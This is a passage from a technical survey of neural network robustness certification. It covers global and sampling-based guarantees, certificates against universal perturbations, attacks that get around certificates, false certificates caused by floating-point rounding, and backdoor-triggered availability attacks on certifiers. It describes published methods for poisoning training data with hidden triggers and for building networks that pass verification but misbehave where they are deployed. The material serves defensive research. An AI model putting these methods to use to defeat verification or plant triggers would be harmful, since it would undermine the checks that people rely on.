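Some guarantees make no assumption about where inputs come from. As explained earlier, no classifier with more than one possible answer can be constant around every point, because its answer has to change somewhere. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid this obstacle by allowing an extra answer, $\bot$, which means that the network abstains. They call a classifier $F$ globally robust at radius $\epsilon$ if any two inputs at most $\epsilon$ apart get the same answer, unless it abstains on at least one of them:

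$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\epsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2)=\bot .$$

To build such a network, they add one more score to its output. Let $j$ be the class with the highest score on $x$, and let $K_i$ be a Lipschitz constant for the score of class $i$. The score for abstaining at radius $r$ is

$$s_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\big\{s_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,r\big\},$$

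which is the highest score a rival could reach if it rose as fast as possible while the leader fell as fast as possible. The network answers $j$ only if $s_j(x)$ is higher still. Take the cat photograph with scores of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", and suppose every constant is 1. At a radius of 0.2 the score for abstaining is 1.8, so the network answers "cat". At 0.4 it is 2.2, so the network abstains.

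Every answer other than $\bot$ therefore has a certificate at radius $r$. Setting $r=\epsilon/2$ makes the network globally robust at radius $\epsilon$. If two inputs at most $\epsilon$ apart had different certified answers, the point halfway between them would lie within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the original network would have to give that point both answers, which is impossible.

The guarantee requires the classifier to abstain in a strip at least $\epsilon$ wide between the classes. In the one-dimensional example from Izza and Marques-Silva, the answer changes at about 0.695. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the classifier abstains between about 0.645 and 0.745, a range that includes the training point 0.7.

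This guarantee covers all future inputs, including those an attacker chooses, because the Lipschitz constants hold across the whole input space. However, a network that always abstains is also globally robust, so training has to ensure that real images rarely fall in the strip. Leino and colleagues do this by treating $\bot$ as a wrong answer for every training image. In 2021 their network classified 63% of MNIST test digits correctly with a certificate at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. We can only estimate how often such a network will answer on future inputs by testing it on a held-out sample, so even a global guarantee needs the statistical guarantee to be informative.

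Verifying global properties of a network that wasn't built this way is much harder. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) computes a sound bound for the entire input domain, but notes that exact global certification is often intractable even when there is no time pressure.

### Checking a whole input distribution by sampling

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, report that formal methods can certify global robustness on confident predictions only for networks with a few hundred parameters. They instead seek a guarantee for nearly every input from a given distribution, which they can check by sampling. For each sampled image, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, called the radius. They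 then look for rules such as "images with a confidence of at least 0.9 have a radius of at least 0.02".

Suppose one such rule is fixed in advance and a sample contains no exception to it. If exceptions had probability $\epsilon$ or more, $n$ independent draws would miss all of them with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. For $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, about 46,000 images bring this bound down to 1%. Blohm and colleagues want to choose the rules after seeing the sample, so their guarantee must cover all combinations of confidence and radius at once. They therefore use a sample large enough to include an exception to every rule whose exceptions have probability at least $\epsilon$. Such a sample is called an $\epsilon$-net. On a plane with confidence on one axis and radius on the other, the exceptions to each rule fill a corner region. These regions have a VC dimension of only 2, whatever the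 size of the images or the network. The required sample is 989,534 images.

A user can apply the result to a new image without running verification on that image. The user finds the image's confidence and takes the smallest radius among sampled images with at least that confidence. With the settings above, fewer than 1% of future images at or above that confidence have a smaller radius, as long as at least 1% of all images reach that confidence. The rule doesn't extend to confidence levels that the sample rarely reached.

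Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the unseen test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211. They trace most of the 19 exceptions to a few unusual splits of the data. In 150 trials they measured the radius with an attack instead of a formal verifier. An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example, so the guarantee in those trials covers only what the same attack would find on future images, and a stronger attack might find smaller radii. The other 80 trials used a verifier, with looser settings and 31,635 images each, and 78 of them were consistent.

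They didn't have a million fresh photographs, so they added Gaussian noise to a limited number of validation images. Their own theorem shows how sensitive the guarantee is to such a substitution. Suppose the sampled distribution and the real one differ by at most $\Lambda$ in the probability they give to any event. If $p_{\min}$ is the share of images that must reach the given confidence, the bound on exceptions rises from $\epsilon/p_{\min}$ to

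$$\frac{\epsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, a difference of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a difference of 0.01 removes it. Noisy copies of a few thousand images almost certainly differ from new photographs by more than that, so the good results are experimental evidence and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. They are still plausible, because the argument depends only on how the confidence values and radii are distributed, and these may differ much less than the images do.

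*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shortage of samples by drawing inputs from a probabilistic program, which generates each example of a class from random choices and can produce as many independent inputs as the verification needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the failure rate to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. The paper also counts an input as robust if only a small share of the random perturbations around it cause an error. Unless that share is zero, this is probabilistic rather than adversarial robustness.

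Izza and Marques-Silva raise two objections to all methods of this kind. A distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and an improbable input can still occur. The first objection is weaker for held-out photographs from the real source, because nobody has to model the distribution, but it applies fully to noisy copies and generated inputs. The second applies to every statistical guarantee, and it matters most when an attacker can supply the improbable input.

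## Can a model be certified against one perturbation shared by many inputs?

The guarantees so far let the attacker choose a different perturbation for every input. Someone who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens or broadcasts a jamming signal has less freedom, because they must settle on one perturbation before the inputs arrive. Against such an attacker, a model keeps at least the accuracy on the left side of this inequality:

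$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big].$$

A model's accuracy under a shared perturbation is at least as high as its robust accuracy. If the model classifies an input correctly under every allowed perturbation, it also does so under whichever one the attacker applies to all inputs. Ordinary per-input certificates therefore cover shared perturbations, but they can understate how robust the model is to them.

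### Two inputs and opposite changes

The earlier classifier answers "A" below 0.5 and "B" above it, so it is correct on an input of class A at 0.49 and one of class B at 0.51. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.02 can fool it on either one, so the certified accuracy under a per-input method is 0%. But fooling it requires increasing the first input and decreasing the second, so a single change applied to both can fool it on at most one, and the shared-perturbation accuracy is 50%.

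The two inputs stay on the correct side by distances of $0.01-\delta$ and $0.01+\delta$. These add up to 0.02 for every $\delta$, so they can't both be negative. Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that a verifier that treats each input separately cannot prove this, however exact it is.

### One search over all the inputs

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, developed the first certification method for this threat that works on any trained network. It starts with bound propagation, which yields a linear lower bound on the lead of the true class over each wrong class $k$ on image $i$:

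$$s_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)-s_k(x_i+\delta)\;\ge\;a_{i,k}\cdot\delta+b_{i,k}\qquad\text{for all}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

A per-input method would now insert the worst $\delta$ for each image separately. Zeng and colleagues instead treat $\delta$ as one unknown shared by all the images and search for the value that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds above zero. Dividing that number by the batch size gives a proven lower limit on the batch's accuracy under any shared perturbation.

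The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each image has one yes-or-no variable for whether all its bounds are positive, and one for each wrong class to mark which class has the lowest bound. A batch of 100 images with ten classes therefore needs 1,000 of these variables, regardless of the network's size. An exact description of the network could need one for every ReLU unit on every image.

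Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 random images, three times per setting. The largest gain was on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits at a radius of 32/255, where certified accuracy rose from 54.3% to 67.0%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were at most 4.3 points. When the linear bounds were too loose to certify any image separately, as for one CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, the shared search also certified none.

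### From a batch to the whole population

The result for a batch applies only to those images, but a user wants to know how the worst shared perturbation would do on future ones. Zeng and colleagues prove a bound for this with a short argument. Let $\delta^\star$ be the perturbation that does the most damage over the whole distribution. Nobody knows what it is, but it depends only on the network and the distribution, not on the batch. For $\delta^\star$, a randomly drawn batch is therefore an ordinary random sample, and the certified share of the batch is unlikely to be much higher than the certified share of the population. The program's minimum is at most the batch's certified share under $\delta^\star$. With probability at least $1-\xi$, every allowed $\delta$ then satisfies

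$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\;\ge\;\text{certified accuracy of the batch}-t,$$

where the allowance $t$ depends only on $\xi$ and the number of images. At 90% confidence it is 3.5 points for 1,000 images and 11.5 points for 100. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for held-out certificates, gives almost the same values.

Picking the best of 1,000 networks on a test set required a larger allowance because the choice biased the result upward. Here the program searches over infinitely many perturbations but needs no such correction, because its choice can only lower the result. As in any held-out test, the images must be drawn independently from the source that the model will face, and must not have been used to train or choose the network.

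For an ordinary network on handwritten digits at 6/255, a batch of 1,000 images gave a shared-perturbation accuracy above 84.73% with 90% confidence. The batch's own certified accuracy must have been about 88%, compared with an average of 78.7% for batches of 100. Some of that rise may be chance, but larger batches should give higher certified accuracy because one perturbation has to work on more images at once. Xu and Singh (2024) prove in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that splitting a data set into batches and averaging the results gives a valid lower bound for the whole set. With one image per batch, that average is the ordinary per-input certified accuracy.

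### Tighter bounds

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image without regard to the others. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, adjusts them jointly. When a ReLU unit's input $z$ may be positive or negative, its output is at least $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, but some choices are more useful than others. For two images with one wrong class each, RACoon also gives the two bounds weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that add up to 1, and uses

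$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^2\lambda_i\,(a_i\cdot\delta+b_i)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^2\lambda_ib_i-\epsilon\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^2\lambda_ia_i\Big\|_1 .$$

If this is positive, at least one image keeps its correct label under every shared perturbation. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, $a_1=-1$, $a_2=1$ and both $b_i$ are 0.01. With equal weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$ cancel, and the result is 0.01. Either input on its own gives $0.01-0.02=-0.01$. RACoon searches jointly for the weights and the slopes in all layers, for both images, that make the result as large as possible. It does this for small groups of images and passes the improved bounds to a mixed-integer program.

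In 14 settings on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, RACoon certified 3 to 22 points more than the method of Zeng and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from adjusting the slopes, which also helps when a verifier does it for each image separately.

Later in 2024, *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, added branch and bound, which splits a problem into one case where a chosen ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. The best per-input verifiers already used branch and bound, so the comparison includes them. The table gives certified accuracy for small networks as a share of the images they classify correctly, averaged over ten batches of 50.

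| Data, training and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Best per-input verifier | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, certified, 2/255 | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, certified, 5/255 | 55.0% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, certified, 0.15 | 60.2% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |

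On all nine networks tested, the best per-input verifier certified more than either of the two earlier methods for shared perturbations, even though it let the attacker choose a different perturbation for each input. Better per-input bounds would therefore have produced much of the improvement reported in 2023 and early 2024. RABBit certified between 0.6 and 4.8 points more than the best per-input verifier.

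The true difference between the two threats is probably larger than that, at least for ordinary networks. On ImageNet in 2016, a universal perturbation needed about 40 times the norm of one made for a single image. RABBit is incomplete, so it may fail to certify much of this extra robustness.

None of these verifiers can handle ImageNet networks. Smoothed classifiers have per-input certificates on ImageNet, and these also cover shared perturbations, but only small ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, while the universal perturbations of 2016 had a norm of about 7.8 on the same scale.

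Progress since 2024 has mostly concerned related problems. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound how far a network's output can differ between any two nearby inputs. Their verifier splits cases by whether a unit's input is higher in the first run of the network or in the second. They suggest that RABBit loses precision by splitting on single units instead, but they did not test their method on universal perturbations. They still describe verification across several runs as much underexplored.

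### Training for the shared threat

Xu and Singh's CITRUS was the first certified training method for universal perturbations. It takes five training images at a time and computes a harmful perturbation for each. It then trains the network to classify each image correctly under the perturbations made for the other four, using interval bounds on a small box around each perturbed image. A perturbation that fools the network on two images must be harmful to at least one image other than the one being trained on, so CITRUS looks for it among the other images' perturbations. A perturbation that works on only one image causes only one error, and CITRUS does not try to defend against it.

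The table compares CITRUS with the best result from three earlier certified training methods. The certified figures are for shared perturbations.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | CITRUS, ordinary accuracy | Best earlier, ordinary accuracy | CITRUS, certified | Best earlier, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.27% | 99.23% | 98.41% | 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04% | 98.75% | 95.61% | 95.37% |
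| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45% | 79.76% | 66.98% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12% | 52.82% | 39.88% | 41.57% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62% | 28.98% | 26.27% | 24.71% |

The 10.3-point gain that Xu and Singh report is in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Certified accuracy in that setting was 1.7 points lower than the best earlier method's. Xu and Singh certified only five images at a time, so all the certified figures are conservative.

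The paper's clearest evidence comes from putting each image's own perturbation back into the training, so that the network also learns to resist attacks made for a single image. At 8/255, this raised certified accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about 13 points, from 63.12% to 50.24%. Training this network with CITRUS takes about 20 hours, compared with four for one of the earlier methods.

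Adversarial training against universal perturbations keeps ordinary accuracy much higher, at up to 94.91%, but the verifier could certify at most 1.51% for networks trained this way. These networks may still withstand many shared perturbations, because the verifier is incomplete and can fail to certify robustness that exists.

### When is this the right certificate?

Xu and Singh argue that attackers often can't compute a new perturbation for every input in real time. They cite attacks with stickers on a camera, with sound played near a voice assistant, and on wireless systems. The certificate applies to such cases if the attacker's choice doesn't depend on the input. It also covers a signal that reaches each recording with a different random delay. Each delayed version is an allowed perturbation, so the accuracy under each is at least the certified value, and so is the average across delays.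 The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who times the signal to a particular spoken word.

The physical change must also act like adding the same vector, within the radius, to every image. A translucent sticker on a lens blends with the scene behind it, so the change in each pixel value depends on the image. A sticker on a road sign moves across the picture as the car approaches, and it usually changes pixels by far more than 8/255.

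The method uses only the trained network, so it also covers a trigger planted by tampering with the training data, if the trigger is small enough. Zeng and colleagues planted one that changed no pixel by more than 5/255, and certified accuracy fell sharply at radii smaller than that. No useful certificate covers the many triggers that change pixels by their full range.

If the attacker can edit each input separately, for example before uploading a photograph, the shared certificate is the wrong one to use. Xu and Singh warn that it could give "a false sense of security". Even letting the attacker choose from a few prepared perturbations weakens the guarantee. If no single perturbation fools the network on more than 5% of inputs, an attacker who picks the best of ten for each input may still succeed on up to 50%. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, two prepared perturbations are enough to succeed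 every time. Such a collection is realistic, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found many different universal perturbations for the same network.

The errors can also be concentrated in one kind of input. A certified shared-perturbation accuracy of 95% doesn't rule out a perturbation that makes the network misread every stop sign, if stop signs make up at most 5% of the images. Researchers can test for this by certifying a batch that contains only stop signs. But they can't use the result to check a single image as it arrives, because for a batch of one, the shared and per-input certificates are the same.

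## Which new attacks can still succeed against a certified model?

A new search method can't find a harmful perturbation within the radius of a valid certificate, because none exists there. For the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, a better search could lower the accuracy under attack by at most 3.3 points. To do more damage, an attacker has to change images in ways the certificates don't cover.

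### Changes outside the certified set

As noted earlier, a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, so a certificate at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 doesn't cover it. The certificate does cover smaller changes of this kind. If no value changes by more than $t$, the $\ell_2$ norm is at most $t\sqrt{3072}$, so the certificate holds for

$$t\le\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx0.009,$$

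or about 2.3 of the 255 levels. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 8/255 covers even less in the other direction. It rules out $\ell_2$ attacks only up to a norm of 0.031, because an attacker can put the whole change into a single value.

The mismatch grows with the size of the image. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by a single level, which nobody would notice, moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.5. A certificate at a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover that change, though the network may well withstand it.

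Many everyday changes are much larger in these norms than they look. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half white. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes 96 values by their full range, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 9.8. Adding 20 levels of red to every pixel gives a norm of 2.5. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) cites earlier attacks that rotate and shift images or change their colours. In one of the paper's own examples, removing all the colour from a photograph made a network misclassify it.

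A verifier can also certify changes like these if someone describes them mathematically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which a camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. Each task specifies the range of values that every pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier must prove that the model's answer stays the same throughout those ranges. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Such a certificate also does not cover other kinds of change, such as different lighting.

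### True certificates for wrong answers

An attacker who ignores the certified radius can aim for an image that the model misclassifies and certifies. Ghiasi and colleagues did this by dropping the norm limit and instead penalising perturbations that are rough or shift the colour balance, so the result resembles natural light and shade. They also optimised the image to lie deep inside the region of the wrong class. Against smoothed classifiers, the attack produced a misclassified image from every test image on which the classifier had not abstained. When the perturbation had to be grey, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of those images.

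The table shows the average certified $\ell_2$ radius before and after the attack:

| Data and noise level | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii on average than the originals at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although the attack tried only ten of the 1,000 classes as targets.

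Networks trained with interval bounds had the same weakness. At 8/255, eight large CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified and certified 28.8% of unaltered images on average, but misclassified and certified 32.7% of the attacked images.

These results don't contradict the theorem. A certificate with radius 0.65 at an attacked image proves only that no perturbation of norm up to 0.65 has changed the answer, and here the attacker used a larger one. If the original is also certified, with a different label and a radius of 0.47, the two certified balls can't overlap, so the perturbation must have a norm of at least 0.65 + 0.47 = 1.12. A valid certificate is therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with the image.

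How much this matters depends on whether the altered images look ordinary. As evidence that they do, Ghiasi and colleagues offer example pictures but no test on human viewers.

The attack also undermines the idea, described earlier, of accepting inputs because they have large robustness radii. Ghiasi and colleagues confirm that simple adversarial examples get weaker certificates, but this pattern can disappear when the attacker also optimises for the certificate.

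Certificates can help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker can skip perturbations smaller than that. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to look for the smallest successful perturbation. The attack found smaller perturbations than comparable attacks 74% more often, and it reduced the median perturbation norm by more than 10%.

### Certificates that rounding makes false

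If a certificate is false, an attack can succeed inside the stated radius. One cause is that the proofs concern real numbers, while computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so a computer that uses it gets

$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,$$

but it gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and the order can depend on the hardware and the software library. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

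Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to produce false certificates. They used an exact verifier on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.1 and 2/255. They took 32 certified test images from each data set and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they searched within the radius for adversarial examples on five common implementations of the same network, and found them in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics cards, accounted for 32 of the 82.

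Images this close to the limit are rare in ordinary use. A less exact verifier certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds happened to protect it from this attack. Jia and Rinard could still mislead that verifier with a network they built for the purpose.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found the same division between ordinary and manipulated networks. Murray tested the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but the network it certifies runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray found false certificates at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. With 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at radii of up to 0.009. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3,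 a search through the certified test images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

Murray then altered the networks' parameters in a way that hardly affects the exact calculation but makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still received a certificate at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of these certified images, or 0.25%. The share was 2.5% for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The search can miss adversarial examples, so the true shares may be higher.

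An attacker who supplies the network can make it pass verification but misbehave on the machine where it is used. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, did this by building networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the calculations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the verifier would then check an ideal network that differs from the one in use.

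Programming errors can do as much harm as rounding. Brau and colleagues cite Tobler and colleagues, who demonstrated this in the original program for globally robust networks. The program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

### How often are verification tools wrong?

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that do take rounding into account. It ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. Of all the runs, 11% ended with a correct verdict, 3% with a wrong one and the rest with none. The wrong verdicts make up 22% of the 1,018 definite ones, but nearly all of them were false alarms. A false certificate corresponds to a wrong "safe" verdict, and only 10 of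 the 265 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all from the same tool.

The larger problem was that these tools could handle networks of at most a few hundred neurons, so the tools can't replace specialised neural network verifiers.

The specialised tools compete every year, and in 2025 the organisers ran into the hardware problem. A tool that reports that a network is not robust has to supply an input that demonstrates this. Kaulen and colleagues found that an input that worked on one machine could fail on another, because the network's output could differ between hardware. They scored the competition once strictly and once with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

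A tolerance can make a robust network count as non-robust, so that two opposite verdicts are both accepted as correct. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) therefore tightened the rules. The input now has to lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers check its output in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

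Under these rules, five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results or missing demonstrations. The winner, which solved 3,164 tasks, had one, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the right answer is usually unknown and a false proof of robustness is generally detected only if another tool finds an input that refutes it.

### Repairs for false certificates

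The simplest idea is to verify at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, for example at 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject it because the size of the rounding errors depends on the network, and an attacker may have chosen the network to make them large.

A sounder approach is to bound the rounding errors. Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and also allow for rounding in the network itself. This works only if the analysis matches how the network runs, so a faster multiplication method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the result.

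Murray's method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The margin must exceed the usual threshold by at least this bound. The check takes milliseconds per input. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on the CIFAR-10 network, where taking measurements in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. The theory doesn't cover networks with smooth activation functions, whose computation involves further rounding.

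Another option is to design the network so that rounding errors can't build up. Suppose all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computed sum is off by at most $E$ and

$$s_0s_1>2E,$$

rounding it to the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ recovers the exact value on any machine. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the robust training of such networks much less than that of ordinary ones. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly and allows a firm bound on the rounding error.

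To guard against programming errors, a verifier could output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Forcing a model to abstain

Even if every certificate is true, an attacker can exploit the rule that a model must abstain on inputs it cannot certify. The attacker can make the model abstain on a single image by pushing it close to the decision boundary. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker with access to the training process can make the model abstain on most inputs.

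An attacker can either supply a manipulated model or add manipulated examples to the training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The certifier then fails to prove robustness, whether or not the prediction is right. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

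The damage depends on what happens to the refused inputs. Suppose a model normally certifies 96% of its inputs and people check the remaining 4%. If the certified share falls by 95 points, they have to check 99%, almost 25 times as many. If they can't do that in time, the operator must either delay answers or accept uncertified ones. Measuring certified accuracy before deployment doesn't reveal this risk, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

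This attack requires more access than the others in this section, because the attacker has to influence training and place the trigger in the inputs. Both are plausible when a company buys trained models or collects training data from the web.

### Language models

For language models, even defining the set of allowed changes is hard. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it, so counting changed words is a poor substitute for a norm. One of the 2025 competition's benchmarks represents each sentence by 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its generated rewordings. The verifier checks a classifier with 128 hidden units on that box. The proof doesn't cover any new rewording that falls outside the box, or the much larger model that produces the numbers.

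Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify models with seven or eight billion parameters, but only against random changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, not against an attacker who picks the worst change. They note that randomised smoothing addresses the worst case, but that it needs many runs per prompt and applies largely to classification, which leaves out most of the free-form text people use these models to write.
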